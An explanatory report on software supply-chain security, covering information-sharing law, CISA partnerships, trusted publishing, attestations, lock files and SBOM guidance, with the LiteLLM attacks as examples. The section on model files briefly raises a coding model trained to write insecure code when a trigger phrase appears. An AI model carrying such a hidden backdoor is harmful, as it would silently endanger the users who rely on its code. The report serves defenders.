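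The Internet Governance Project argues that the law never achieved much even when it was in force. Its best evidence concerns Automated Indicator Sharing, a government system for passing threat data between computers. Participation fell 65% from its 2020 peak, to 18 federal and 87 other participants in 2024. The volume of data rose that year, but a single private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. Many recipients ignored the data because it lacked the context needed to act on it.

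These are serious failings in the government's main automated channel, but they are weaker evidence about the law as a whole. The law also protects companies that share with one another or through an ISAC, and the figures do not include those exchanges. A company could reasonably leave the automated system because its data was poor and still depend on the law whenever its staff discussed an attack with a competitor.

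### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 law protects shared information, but companies and agencies also need somewhere to meet. For nearly two decades they used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2006. Each sector had a council of companies and trade associations, which met with a matching council of government agencies.

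American law normally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and keep public records. CIPAC was exempt, so a utility could describe a weakness in its systems without making the weakness public.

In March 2025 Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished the council. Oil and gas companies stopped giving the government the findings of a cybersecurity working group and cancelled a spring meeting, because they no longer knew what they could safely say. Their response is better evidence that legal protection matters than any of the predictions about the 2015 law, because it is something companies actually did. However, it comes from one sector, and the companies may also have been reacting to how abruptly the department ended the partnership.

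The department announced a replacement in the summer of 2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It keeps the sector councils and adds regional councils, industry councils for businesses that span several sectors, and cross-sector councils for problems that several sectors share. Industries chose their own representatives under CIPAC, but CISA's director now has the final say on members.

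Accounts conflict on whether the old protections have returned. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) says ANCHOR-CI preserves them. Smart Cities Dive says ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections, and quotes worried officials from the health care and water ISACs. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, said the government still had to deal with the legal risks that often stop companies from discussing incidents.

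Part of the disagreement may come from treating several protections as one. The department's official notice, as quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on open meetings, so private discussion is possible again. But a department notice cannot stop a customer from suing a company. That protection has to come from Congress, and for now ANCHOR-CI relies mainly on the 2015 law for it, which Congress has been renewing for a few months at a time.

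The new councils could suit shared AI software better than the old ones. Andersen told Cybersecurity Dive in February that CIPAC had never explicitly focused on cybersecurity, and that CISA wanted to include operators who had no clear place in it. AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals, lists "entities in emerging industries" among the new councils' possible members.

A package registry or an open-source foundation might qualify, perhaps through an industry council or a cross-sector one. Neither has a reserved seat, and CISA would have to approve them. The arrangement lasts only two years, but the department can renew it any number of times.

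### CISA's capacity

Most of these arrangements need CISA's staff. The agency runs the JCDC, manages ANCHOR-CI, helps run Gold Eagle and would have a part in a federal AI-ISAC. In its 2025 plan for a government shutdown, the Department of Homeland Security counted 2,540 CISA employees. For 2026, the administration requested about $2.4 billion for the agency, roughly half a billion less than the year before.

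Cybersecurity Dive described CISA's ranks as "depleted" in February 2026, when the agency was working on a plan to hire more people. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, points out that Congress already gave CISA the job of warning people about vulnerabilities. He would restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with industry instead of creating a clearinghouse under the Treasury. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that in October CISA was missing from the government's latest AI security project.

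CISA's own security has also raised doubts. Moussouris notes that the agency left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public GitHub repository for six months. An exposed master key led to LiteLLM's October compromise in less than six months. Companies that send CISA details of unpatched flaws will want to know what the agency has changed since.

### A government hub or industry groups

Supporters of a government hub argue that only the state can combine intelligence about foreign attackers with reports from every sector. A hub can also serve organisations that companies have little reason to help. Industry groups tend to serve their members, which are unlikely to include a rural water utility. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, thinks Gold Eagle could be particularly valuable to local governments and small operators that lack the staff to find flaws themselves.

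The main arguments for relying on industry are speed and trust. Lorenc says most people who find a flaw will keep reporting it to the software's maintainers, and will go to a national body only when the problem needs national coordination. Three private projects appeared at about the same time as Gold Eagle. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells fixes. Stamos concludes that the private sector is doing a great job and that the government doesn't need to step in.

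Some of the people who make this case have a stake in it, including Lorenc, whose company runs Athena. Private efforts have also had mixed results. The Internet Governance Project cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as proof that decentralised work succeeds, but maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Removing the government hub would not give those maintainers more time to fix the rest.

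Moussouris raises a stronger objection to any central store of unpatched flaws. An attacker who broke into it could learn about flaws in a thousand projects at once. The same objection applies to the EU's reporting platform and to Anthropic's unreported findings. Gold Eagle creates another target, probably containing flaws from many finders. The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by keeping only the reports that need national coordination and deleting the details once a fix is out.

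The choice between government and industry is easier for malicious packages than for flaws. Registries and security companies have to act first, and government is more useful over the following days, when investigators need evidence from many organisations. Neither can do its part well if companies withhold information for legal reasons, so even people who prefer industry groups have good reason to want the 2015 law renewed.

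In Britain, the legal status of the National Cyber Security Centre reduces some of the same risks. The Centre belongs to GCHQ, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover, so a journalist cannot use the Act to obtain a company's report from it. In 2023 the Centre signed a memorandum with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, confirming that the Centre would not pass on what a company had told it in confidence without first seeking the company's consent.

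These protections have no expiry date, which gives British companies more certainty than American companies have had since 2025. But they do not stop a customer from suing, and they make it difficult for outsiders to check what an intelligence agency does with the reports. The Centre also brings in outside experts through a scheme called Industry 100, in which companies lend it staff part-time and keep paying them. This works for banks and software companies, but not for volunteer maintainers, who have no employer to pay for their time.

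## Verifying who published a package and how it was built

Companies and agencies can share a warning only after somebody has noticed an attack, but several other measures work before anyone installs the code. Registries can check who is publishing a package and which build pipeline is uploading it, and users can refuse versions that they have not chosen or that were published only a few hours earlier.

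### Two-factor login

A maintainer with two-factor login signs in to the registry with a password and a second proof of identity, usually a code from a phone or a small hardware key.

Attackers can steal login codes as well as passwords. In September 2025, the maintainer of chalk and debug, two widely used JavaScript packages, entered his password and code on a fake npm page, and the attackers published malicious versions of his packages. A hardware key would have resisted this attack because it responds only to the genuine website. According to PyPI's review of 2025, just over half of its active users had a phishing-resistant login method such as this.

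Two-factor login also doesn't protect the keys that programs use, so it could not have stopped either LiteLLM release. The attackers used a stolen PyPI key in March. The GitHub tokens stolen in October came from people who had already completed two-factor login.

### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023, replaces a permanent publishing key with one that a named build pipeline requests for each release:

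1. The maintainer tells PyPI which repository and which release script may publish the package.
2. When the script runs, the platform hosting it (GitHub, for example) issues a signed statement of which repository and script are running.
3. PyPI checks the platform's signature and compares the statement with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, PyPI issues a key that expires after 15 minutes, and the script uses it to upload the package.

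Npm, RubyGems and Rust's registry have since adopted the same approach. In December 2025 GitHub also cancelled npm's older keys, many of which had no expiry date.

Trusted publishing would very probably have stopped the March release, because the malicious version of Trivy would have found no permanent key to steal. However, if LiteLLM had let the environment where Trivy ran request publishing keys, malware in the scanner could have requested one and published immediately. LiteLLM therefore also needed to separate scanning from publishing, as it did after the attack.

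The method makes the pipeline a more attractive target, and pipelines have their own weaknesses. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* traces the original Trivy break-in to a GitHub setting called `pull_request_target`, which can run code proposed by a stranger and give it access to the project's secrets. PyPI advises maintainers to avoid this setting and recommends Zizmor, a free tool that finds such mistakes. Maintainers can also require a person to approve each release before PyPI will accept it.

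Mozilla.ai, which offers a competitor to LiteLLM, publishes its package this way. Its article *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* concludes that a compromised developer account "cannot be used to publish a malicious package". That is not true in general, because the attacker behind LiteLLM's October release used developers' GitHub tokens to publish through the approved pipeline.

### Signatures and provenance attestations

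A digital signature lets anyone check that a file has not changed since a particular person or program signed it. Maintainers used to need a permanent private key to sign files, which they could lose or have stolen. Sigstore, a free service within the Linux Foundation, removes the need for a permanent key. The signer logs in through an existing account or pipeline identity and receives a certificate that is valid for about ten minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected.

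A provenance attestation is a statement, signed in this way, of which source code and pipeline produced a file. When someone uploads a package to PyPI with an attestation, the registry checks that the attestation matches the file and the registered publisher. Users can check it again after downloading. PyPI points out that if a project normally provides attestations and a new release has none, somebody may have bypassed the usual pipeline.

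SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google started and OpenSSF now maintains, grades how far users can rely on these statements.

| SLSA build level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Tampering with the package after the build |
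| 3 | The service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Interference from other builds, and forgery by a malicious build step |

Level 3 would be a strong defence against a repeat of the Trivy attack, in which a tool inside the pipeline stole secrets. A malicious tool could still alter the product, but it could not steal the signing key and use it elsewhere.

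### A valid signature on malicious code

LiteLLM had most of these protections by October. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) lists a separate release repository, trusted publishing, signed container images, and immutable version tags on one of its two public container registries. The release pipeline then signed the malicious version like any other. Cornelißen notes that its signature and origin therefore looked correct.

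An attestation states which pipeline produced a file, and the attestations looked correct because LiteLLM's pipeline had produced this one. The attacker had changed the pipeline's instructions so that it fetched code from a lookalike repository. A typical GitHub attestation names the repository that the release script belongs to, but the script can download code from somewhere else while it runs. SLSA's build levels do not require a complete list of those downloads, and a higher build level does not help against someone with the right to decide what the pipeline builds.

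A comparison with the public source code would have exposed the attack. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, checked every file in the release's source archive against LiteLLM's repository. Apart from five edited files, the archive matched a later state of the code instead of the version tag it was supposed to come from. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. The fifth added a single line that made the build tool include a folder called `cook`, which held the malware. The folder was missing from the source archive, but its contents were in the packages that most users install.

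The harmless edits are why few people automate this comparison. A tool that rejected every difference would also have rejected LiteLLM's genuine releases. Projects can solve this with reproducible builds, in which anyone who builds the same source gets an identical file, but these take considerable work.

SLSA added a second set of levels for source code in November 2025. At the higher levels, the hosting service certifies that a project's protection rules were in force when a change was added, and the top level requires review by two people. A user who required such a certificate for LiteLLM's real repository should have been able to reject the October release, since the lookalike could not have had one. Two-person review alone would have been a weaker safeguard, because the attacker had tokens from three people.

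LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key two days after the attack. Since 15 November, according to LiteLLM, it has used Sigstore's short-lived certificates instead of a stored key. This makes it harder to steal a key and sign images elsewhere. The change would not have prevented the October release, because the pipeline was signing on request and the attacker did not need to steal a key.

### Who reads the signatures

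According to PyPI's review of 2025, more than 50,000 projects had adopted trusted publishing, which accounted for over a fifth of the files uploaded that year. About 17% of uploads carried an attestation. These figures are a year old and have probably risen, because the attacks of 2026 gave maintainers good reason to switch to trusted publishing, as telnyx did.

Scientific software seems to be further behind. Pengyin Shan, of the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, manually checked 30 high-performance and quantum computing projects. Two of them published signed releases, one had an attestation and none had a software bill of materials.

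Users also have to look at the signatures, and AI coding assistants now install much of the software that developers use. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether the assistants check first. Shan chose six research projects by a random procedure and made nine copies of each:

- an unmodified copy
- four copies with one valid signal each: a signed release, an attestation, a software bill of materials, or a statement of the project's official channels
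- two copies with a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer, as a forger might provide
- a copy with all four valid signals
- a copy in which the project's own descriptive files contradicted one another

Shan asked three models to install these copies. The models ran under two kinds of control program, one that requested approval for each command and one that did not. Shan published the plan in sealed form before the first trial and scored the models from the computer's logs, not from their own reports of what they had done.

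The assistant opened a signal before deciding whether to install in 9 of 1,920 trials (0.5%), all with Claude Sonnet 5, which did so in 2.5% of its trials. No assistant ever ran a command to check a signature or attestation, so the forged ones were exactly as effective as the genuine ones. Asking for approval made no visible difference, but a script granted every request, and a human might have refused some.

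Shan also ran 194 trials with three more powerful models. One of them, Kimi K2.6, opened a signal once. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive at about a dollar per trial, opened none in 50 trials.

The setup may have made the assistants less likely to check packages. The machines had no internet connection, so the assistants could not consult Sigstore's public log, and about two thirds of the installation commands failed because they could not download other packages. The assistants were also installing from a local folder they had been given, which may seem safer than downloading a package by name. Nobody asked them to verify anything, but developers don't usually ask either, and the result was so close to zero that a better setup probably wouldn't change the conclusion much.

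Shan recommends building the check into the program that runs the assistant, so that it happens before every installation regardless of the model's output. The same reasoning applies to human developers, who have to know about npm's command for verifying signatures and attestations and run it themselves. An installer that refused packages that failed the check would protect far more users, once enough packages carried attestations to make this practical.

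### Pinning and waiting

Users can protect themselves without relying on the maintainer's pipeline. A lock file lists the exact version of every package a project uses, including indirect dependencies, with a hash, or fingerprint, of each file. The installer computes the hash of each download and stops if it doesn't match the one in the lock file. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a command many developers use to record their packages, saves names and versions but not hashes.

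In the March litellm attack, pinning a version gave more protection than checking a hash. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies* points out that the malicious packages were real PyPI uploads with valid hashes. A project with a lock file from the week before was safe because the file specified an older version. A developer who created or updated a lock file during the attack would have recorded the malware's hash, and the installer's hash check would then have passed.

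An installer can cover that gap with a waiting period, ignoring any version uploaded too recently. PyPI recommends setting the period once for the whole computer so that it applies to every installation. The installer uv already had this option in March, and PyPI expected pip to accept settings such as "three days" from April. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the wait for security fixes.

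Three days would have been ample for both LiteLLM releases, but not for malware that stays hidden for a month.

If every user waited before installing new releases, malware might go unnoticed for longer, since an ordinary user found the March malware. But a security researcher reported the October release, and companies that sell malware detection have a strong reason to examine new releases immediately. PyPI also gives extra weight to reports from people with a good record, and their reports triggered an automatic quarantine of telnyx in March. A waiting period is most useful when somebody is paying such people to examine new releases.

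| Measure | Who checks what | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Registry or code host checks the person logging in | No help: attackers used a key | No help: stolen tokens had already passed the check |
| Trusted publishing | Registry checks which pipeline is uploading | Very probably would have stopped it | In use, and did not stop it |
| Signature or attestation | User's software checks which pipeline built the file | Useful only if users already expected one | Valid |
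| Lock file with hashes | Installer checks the version and file | Protected users with an earlier lock file | Same |
| Three-day wait | Installer checks the upload date | Would have protected users | Would have protected users |
| Comparison with public source | Researcher or user compares the files | Would have revealed it | Revealed it, but only after release |

### Model files

A model's creator can sign it much like a package. OpenSSF released a tool for this in 2025. It computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The user's software recomputes the hashes to find any file that somebody has changed, added or removed. The signature shows who released the model, but a criminal can sign a malicious model too, so signatures are useful only to users who know whose signature to expect.

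Users can also pin a Hugging Face model to one version by passing that version's fingerprint to the standard loading library. This is especially worthwhile for models with custom code, because the code can otherwise change between runs.

Hugging Face's scanning requires nothing from users, but it can miss dangerous files. The Safetensors file format avoids this problem by leaving no place for code. Each file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers. The loader copies them into memory and never calls a function named in the file.

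Using safetensors is more dependable than restricting what a pickle file may do. In 2025, for example, PyTorch's developers disclosed and fixed a flaw in its restricted loading mode that let a malicious file run code. However, safetensors does not protect against custom code in the same repository, and a model's weights can also be harmful. Somebody could train a coding model to write insecure programs when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and neither the file format nor a signature would reveal this.

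### Who pays and who sets the rules

Google's open-source security team funded much of the work on trusted publishing and attestations at PyPI, and the security company Trail of Bits did a large part of it. Most of the money for PyPI's security, including Alpha-Omega's funding, comes from large technology companies, which are also among PyPI's heaviest users.

Public money is less common. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has paid for work on widely used open-source software since 2022, and its first projects included Ruby's package tools. It pays for maintenance because many public and private services depend on the software, whether or not a company will sponsor it.

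In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation, the charity that runs PyPI, withdrew from a $1.5 million grant from the US National Science Foundation because of its conditions. The money would have paid for tools to inspect every new PyPI upload automatically. The terms barred the charity from running diversity programmes, even with other money, and it feared that the government could demand the grant back after it had been spent. The work can now go ahead because Anthropic promised the charity the same amount in January 2026, to be paid over two years and largely for security.

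Registries set their own publishing rules. In February 2024, CISA and an OpenSSF working group published the *Principles for Package Repository Security*, which registries can use to measure their security on a common scale from level 0 to level 3. A registry at level 1 offers two-factor login and has a way to receive reports of flaws. Level 2 requires two-factor login for the maintainers of critical packages, and level 3 requires it for all maintainers and adds support for provenance. The *Principles* recommends that every registry reach at least level 1, but nobody can enforce this. It is probably most useful to registry staff applying for funding, since they and the funder can use it to decide what to build next.

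### The burden on volunteers

In July 2022 PyPI announced that maintainers of its most downloaded packages, which it labeled "critical", would have to use two-factor login. Markus Unterwaditzer, who maintained a small package called atomicwrites, deleted and re-uploaded it to lose the label. This removed the old versions, which broke other people's software. Unterwaditzer objected to doing extra work so that companies could meet their security requirements with code he had written for fun. The developer Armin Ronacher argued at the time that publishing something popular should not create new duties, and that companies wanting assurances could arrange their own checks.

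PyPI offered 4,000 free hardware keys from Google to reduce the cost of requiring a second factor at login. It went ahead with the requirement and extended it to everyone in 2024. The registry still receives hundreds of new projects a day, so the requirement has not put most people off, though this doesn't show how many existing maintainers gave up. The case for the requirement is still strong, because a second factor takes a few minutes to set up and a stolen account can harm thousands of strangers.

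Trusted publishing can save volunteers work, since they no longer have to store and replace a key. But it works only on platforms that PyPI supports, which it listed in April 2026 as GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. A volunteer who prefers a small independent host would have to move if the method became compulsory. Compulsory use would also increase reliance on GitHub, where attackers gained access to around 4,000 internal repositories in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *How to combat the new threats in open-source libraries* (2026). These are good reasons to keep trusted publishing optional for now and to encourage its use for the most downloaded packages.

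Requiring two people to approve a release would be much harder on volunteers, because many packages have only one maintainer. Even LiteLLM, a company with paid engineers, relaxed its approval rule to publish fixes faster. Lock files and waiting periods require no work from maintainers, only from the companies that install the software, which can usually afford it.

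## What a software bill of materials records and whether it helps against malicious code

Some malicious releases will get past lock files and waiting periods, and a company then has to find each product that contains one. A software bill of materials (SBOM) can make that search much faster. People in the field often compare it to the ingredient list on packaged food.

The US government first described what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain in 2021. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* replaced that description on 29 July 2026. The NSA, the FBI and 15 agencies from 13 other countries co-wrote the new guidance, which covers all software, including open-source software and AI systems. CISA received more than 90 comments on a draft, according to HSToday's *CISA Updates Software Bill of Materials Guidance to Strengthen Supply Chain Security*.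 The guidance is not legally binding, but buyers can use it to decide what to request from suppliers.

### Seventeen fields

Nine of the fields describe the SBOM itself:

| Field | What it records | New in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Who made the SBOM | No |
| Author signature | A digital signature from the author | Yes |
| Data format name | The format of the file | Yes |
| Data format version | The version of that format | Yes |
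| Generation context | Whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build | Yes |
| Timestamp | When the author last changed the SBOM | No |
| Tool name | The program that produced the SBOM | Yes |
| Tool version | The version of that program | Yes |
| SBOM version | Which edition of the SBOM this is | Yes |

The other eight describe each component:

| Field | What it records | New in 2026? |
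|---|---|---|
| Name | The name its producer gave it | No |
| Version | The producer's version number | No |
| Producer | Who created it | No, but the 2021 version said "supplier" |
| Identifiers | Standard labels that a program can look up in a database | No |
| Dependency relationship | Which component needs which | No |
| Hash value | A fingerprint of the component's executable file | Yes |
| Hash algorithm | The method that produced the fingerprint | Yes |
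| Licence | The terms of use | Yes |

For anyone looking for malicious code, the hash is probably the most useful addition. In the Trivy attack, for example, the version number alone could not distinguish a clean copy from a malicious one. A hash can do this, but only after investigators have published the hash of the malicious file.

The signature lets a recipient confirm who made the SBOM and that nobody has changed it since. Without one, an intruder could hide a package by deleting its entry. But a signature does not show that the list was accurate when it was signed.

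The generation context matters because a product's SBOM can differ depending on when it is made. An SBOM made from source code, before the build, lists the packages the developers asked for, while one made from the finished program lists what went into it. *sbom-unifier* (2026), a paper on combining the output of several tools, reports that source-based SBOMs are widely used. Someone making an SBOM from source may not have the executable files. Under the guidance, they should then mark the hashes as unknown.

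### Coverage, unknown information and frequency

The 2021 version required only direct dependencies because the tools of the time could do little more. An SBOM should now list every component, including transitive dependencies. CISA says the list should be complete enough that, if a component is missing from it, the recipient can conclude that a new vulnerability in that component does not affect them. SBOM authors may leave out files that contain no code and may link to separate SBOMs for individual components, provided the recipient can open them.

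No author knows everything about every component, so under the guidance, authors should state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. For a volunteer project with no clear producer, for example, the author should record the component's provenance as unknown. Recipients can then investigate the gap instead of guessing what a blank field means.

Every new version of a product should have a new SBOM, even if the only change is an updated dependency. SBOM authors should also issue a corrected SBOM when they find a mistake. Keeping SBOMs current is harder for online services, whose operators may release several versions a day. CISA acknowledges that sending customers a new file each time could overwhelm both operators and customers, and suggests that programs could collect the data automatically instead.

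### An entry for one Python package

The following entry comes from an SBOM for deepface, an open-source face recognition project. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, print the original, which is laid out here for easier reading:

```
ABOUT THE SBOM
Format:       CycloneDX 1.5
Made:         17 October 2024, 12:28 UTC
Tool:         cdxgen 10.10.4

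ABOUT ONE COMPONENT
Name:         facenet-pytorch
Version:      2.5.3
Author:       Tim Esler
Licence:      MIT
Identifier:   pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3
```

The identifier is a package URL, or purl, which combines the registry, the package's name and its version. A program can search thousands of SBOMs for an exact purl without confusing the PyPI package with an npm package of the same name. An SBOM that followed the 2026 guidance would also have a signature, a generation context and a hash for the package.

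CycloneDX, the format of this example, comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. The other common format, SPDX, comes from the Linux Foundation. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format and names these two. It has dropped a third, SWID tags, because few tools support it. Both formats can carry the same facts under different labels:

| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 2.3 |
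|---|---|---|
| List of packages | `components` | `packages` |
| Package version | `version` | `versionInfo` |
| Package URL | `purl` | An entry in `externalRefs` |
| Licence | `licenses` | `licenseDeclared` and `licenseConcluded` |
| Which package needs which | `dependencies` | `relationships` |
| Date of the SBOM | `timestamp` in `metadata` | `created` in `creationInfo` |
| The product itself | In `metadata` | In `packages`, alongside its dependencies |

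### Illustration: searching for LiteLLM 1.82.8

This example is invented, although the attack behind it was real. On the afternoon of 24 March 2026, the company that makes Ward Helper, the imaginary hospital assistant, learns that LiteLLM 1.82.8 is malicious. It has an SBOM for every release of its twelve products. An analyst searches them all for `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8` and gets one match within a minute:

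```
Ward Helper 4.3
  needs crewai
    needs litellm 1.82.8   <- match
```

LiteLLM came with CrewAI, without anyone on the Ward Helper team choosing it. The search found it because the SBOM included transitive dependencies. An SBOM that met only the 2021 rule could have listed CrewAI but not LiteLLM. The company can now withdraw version 4.3, warn the hospitals that installed it and replace every credential the product could reach. Without SBOMs, the analyst would have had to ask twelve teams, and some would not have known the answer.

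But the malicious version is also in three places that the search misses.

The first is the laptop of a developer who installed CrewAI that morning to try it out. Pip fetched the newest LiteLLM with it. An SBOM describes a particular piece of software, which CISA calls the "target component", and the company makes one for each release. The developer's experiment was never part of a release, so no SBOM describes it. Her laptop may hold more valuable credentials than the product does. Much the same was true of the engineer's machine that led FutureSearch to discover the March attack, and a search of product SBOMs would not have found that machine.

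The second is a code scanner in the build pipeline. It uses LiteLLM to send code to an AI model for review. CISA defines a dependency as a component that is "necessary for the operation" of another. Ward Helper runs without the scanner, so neither the scanner nor its copy of LiteLLM belongs in Ward Helper's SBOM. By the same definition, even a complete and accurate SBOM for LiteLLM would not have listed Trivy, the tool through which attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing key. The company could ask for the scanner's own SBOM, but it would have to think of doing so.

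The new fields for the tool's name and version could help in one such case. Trivy can produce SBOMs as well as scan for vulnerabilities. A company that used it to produce SBOMs could search those fields for Trivy 0.69.4 to find the builds in which the malicious scanner had run.

The third place is another of the company's products, an appointment system. Its SBOM has the generation context "before build", because a tool made it from the source code on Monday, when the newest LiteLLM was still clean. On Tuesday morning the pipeline built the product without pinned versions and installed 1.82.8. The SBOM still lists Monday's version, so the search finds nothing. The company has broken the rule on frequency, which requires a new SBOM when a build brings in an updated dependency. The analyst should at least have been able to tell from the generation context that the list might not match the finished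 product.

Better SBOMs would fix only the last of these misses. To find the laptop and the scanner, the company needs other records, such as download logs from its internal package store, pipeline logs and lists of the software installed on each machine.

### What a match is worth

An SBOM can speed up the search only after somebody has recognised a version as malicious. An SBOM made an hour before PyPI's first report about LiteLLM in March would have listed version 1.82.8 like any other package. The October release could also have come with an accurate SBOM, because the malware was inside the LiteLLM package itself, with no suspicious extra component to list.

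A software bill of materials (SBOM) sometimes contains a useful clue to malicious code, as in the attack on Axios. Anyone who compared an SBOM for a poisoned version with one for the previous version would have seen an unfamiliar new dependency, which was the malicious package. But someone would have had to make the comparison and look into the package, and by then the malicious code might already have run on the machine that built the software.

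SBOMs do not stop malicious packages from being installed. Pip does not check an SBOM before it downloads a package, and many tools make the SBOM from a list of packages that the installer has already selected. A company can set its pipeline to reject any build whose SBOM contains a known malicious package. This would keep the product from reaching customers, but the package might already have stolen credentials from the build machine.

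Once a version is known to be malicious, however, a match in an SBOM means more than it does for an ordinary flaw. For ordinary flaws, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, gave accurate SBOMs to two vulnerability scanners and checked the alerts by hand in 16 open-source projects. Of the 113 alerts, 104 (92%) were false alarms, mainly because the projects contained the flawed code but never used it.

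Malicious code in a package usually runs even if the product never calls it. For example, a supplier could not have dismissed an alert about LiteLLM 1.82.8 with a VEX statement that its product never calls the affected code. Security teams that have learned to distrust SBOM alerts should therefore not treat a match with a malicious package as a likely false alarm.

### How far tools agree

All this depends on the SBOM being right. In *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security*, O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues (2025) found that earlier research consistently described the tools for making SBOMs as often immature and incomplete. Larger studies have since measured the problem and explained much of it.

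Wang and colleagues ran six tools on 3,287 popular GitHub projects, written mainly in C or C++, Java or Python. For each pair of tools, they counted the packages that both had listed and divided that number by the length of the longer list. Agreement averaged about 8% for C and C++, 13% for Java and 10% for Python. They repeated the test a year later, in October 2025, with newer versions of the tools, and agreement had not improved.

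These averages make the tools look slightly worse than they are. One of the six, ScanCode, listed no dependencies in a sample of Python projects, so every comparison that includes it comes out near zero. But even without ScanCode, the Python average is only about 13%, and the two tools that agreed most on Python shared only a third of the packages they listed.

To check the tools' accuracy, the researchers worked out the dependencies of 100 Python projects by hand. GitHub's command-line tool did best, finding 58.5% of the packages, but it produced usable SBOMs for only 36 of the projects. Cdxgen, the official CycloneDX tool, found 43% across 98 projects. The tools did poorly partly because the projects' developers had not specified a version for about three quarters of the packages, so a tool had to leave the version blank or guess.

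Zhou and colleagues tested two tools, Syft and Trivy, on projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP, and found that the two agreed on every package and version. This differs from the earlier findings because every project in the test had a lock file, so the tools only had to read the versions from it.

Lock files are therefore the best available starting point for an SBOM. However, Zhou and colleagues used the lock file as both the input and the correct answer, so they showed that the tools could copy it accurately but did not show that it matched what the developers installed. Many Python projects also lack a lock file. Only 23 of the 243 projects in the study's original sample had one, and all 243 used the package manager Poetry. The researchers could automatically create one for only 42 of the rest, although they say that other package managers would have worked in more cases.

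Even when a project has a lock file, tools can differ in what they include in an SBOM. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested three tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. The table shows the average share of lock-file packages that each tool reported, and what happened when the researchers removed the lock files.

| Tool | JavaScript | Rust | Without a lock file |
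|---|---|---|---|
| Syft | 44% | 100% | Empty SBOM |
| Trivy | 33% | 84% | Empty SBOM |
| cdxgen | 99% | 99% | Nearly complete for JavaScript if installation succeeded; 3% for Rust |

The low JavaScript figures come mainly from a choice about scope. Syft and Trivy leave out many development dependencies, which programmers need to test or build a product but which the finished product does not use. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages the product needed and none of the 4,930 development packages. By CISA's definition of a dependency, Syft's shorter list is arguably correct. But attackers also target development packages, which run on machines that hold many credentials. Prado and colleagues recommend keeping two SBOMs, one for development and one for the finished product, with a standard label showing why each package is included. Keeping both would also help with the scanner in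 the LiteLLM illustration if the company included its pipeline tools in the development SBOM.

The empty SBOMs are more worrying because Syft and Trivy produced them without an error or warning. An analyst who searched them for LiteLLM would get no matches and might report that the company was safe.

Trivy's result for Rust also differs between the two studies, at 100% in the earlier one and 84% in the later one. The studies used different versions of Trivy and different projects, which may explain the difference. Tool updates can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues found that after a year of updates, a tool's new list for a Python project matched its old list by only 47% on average. A company that compares SBOMs from two releases to look for unexpected packages should therefore use the same version of the tool for both, or it may waste time investigating differences caused by the tool.

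### Packages that disappear

GitHub can generate an SBOM for any project it hosts if the owner has switched on the list of dependencies. For *Beyond Compliance* (2026), Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues collected 10,000 of these SBOMs, 1,000 for each of ten programming languages. Among the Swift SBOMs, 98.8% gave a version for every direct dependency, compared with only 29.9% of the Python ones.

When GitHub's tool has no version for a direct dependency, it also leaves out every package that the dependency brings in. If a developer lists CrewAI in her project without a version, as in `pip install crewai`, GitHub's SBOM would include CrewAI but not LiteLLM, and a search for the malicious version of LiteLLM would find nothing. The SBOM would still show that CrewAI's version is missing, so an analyst who knew that CrewAI brings in LiteLLM could search for CrewAI as well and follow up each product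 that contains it.

A search can also miss a package that the bill of materials lists under a different name. Prado and colleagues describe a JavaScript package that came from a developer's own copy on GitHub instead of npm. Trivy listed it by its version number, cdxgen by a fingerprint of its source code and Syft by its download address. An exact search for the name and version would have found only Trivy's entry.

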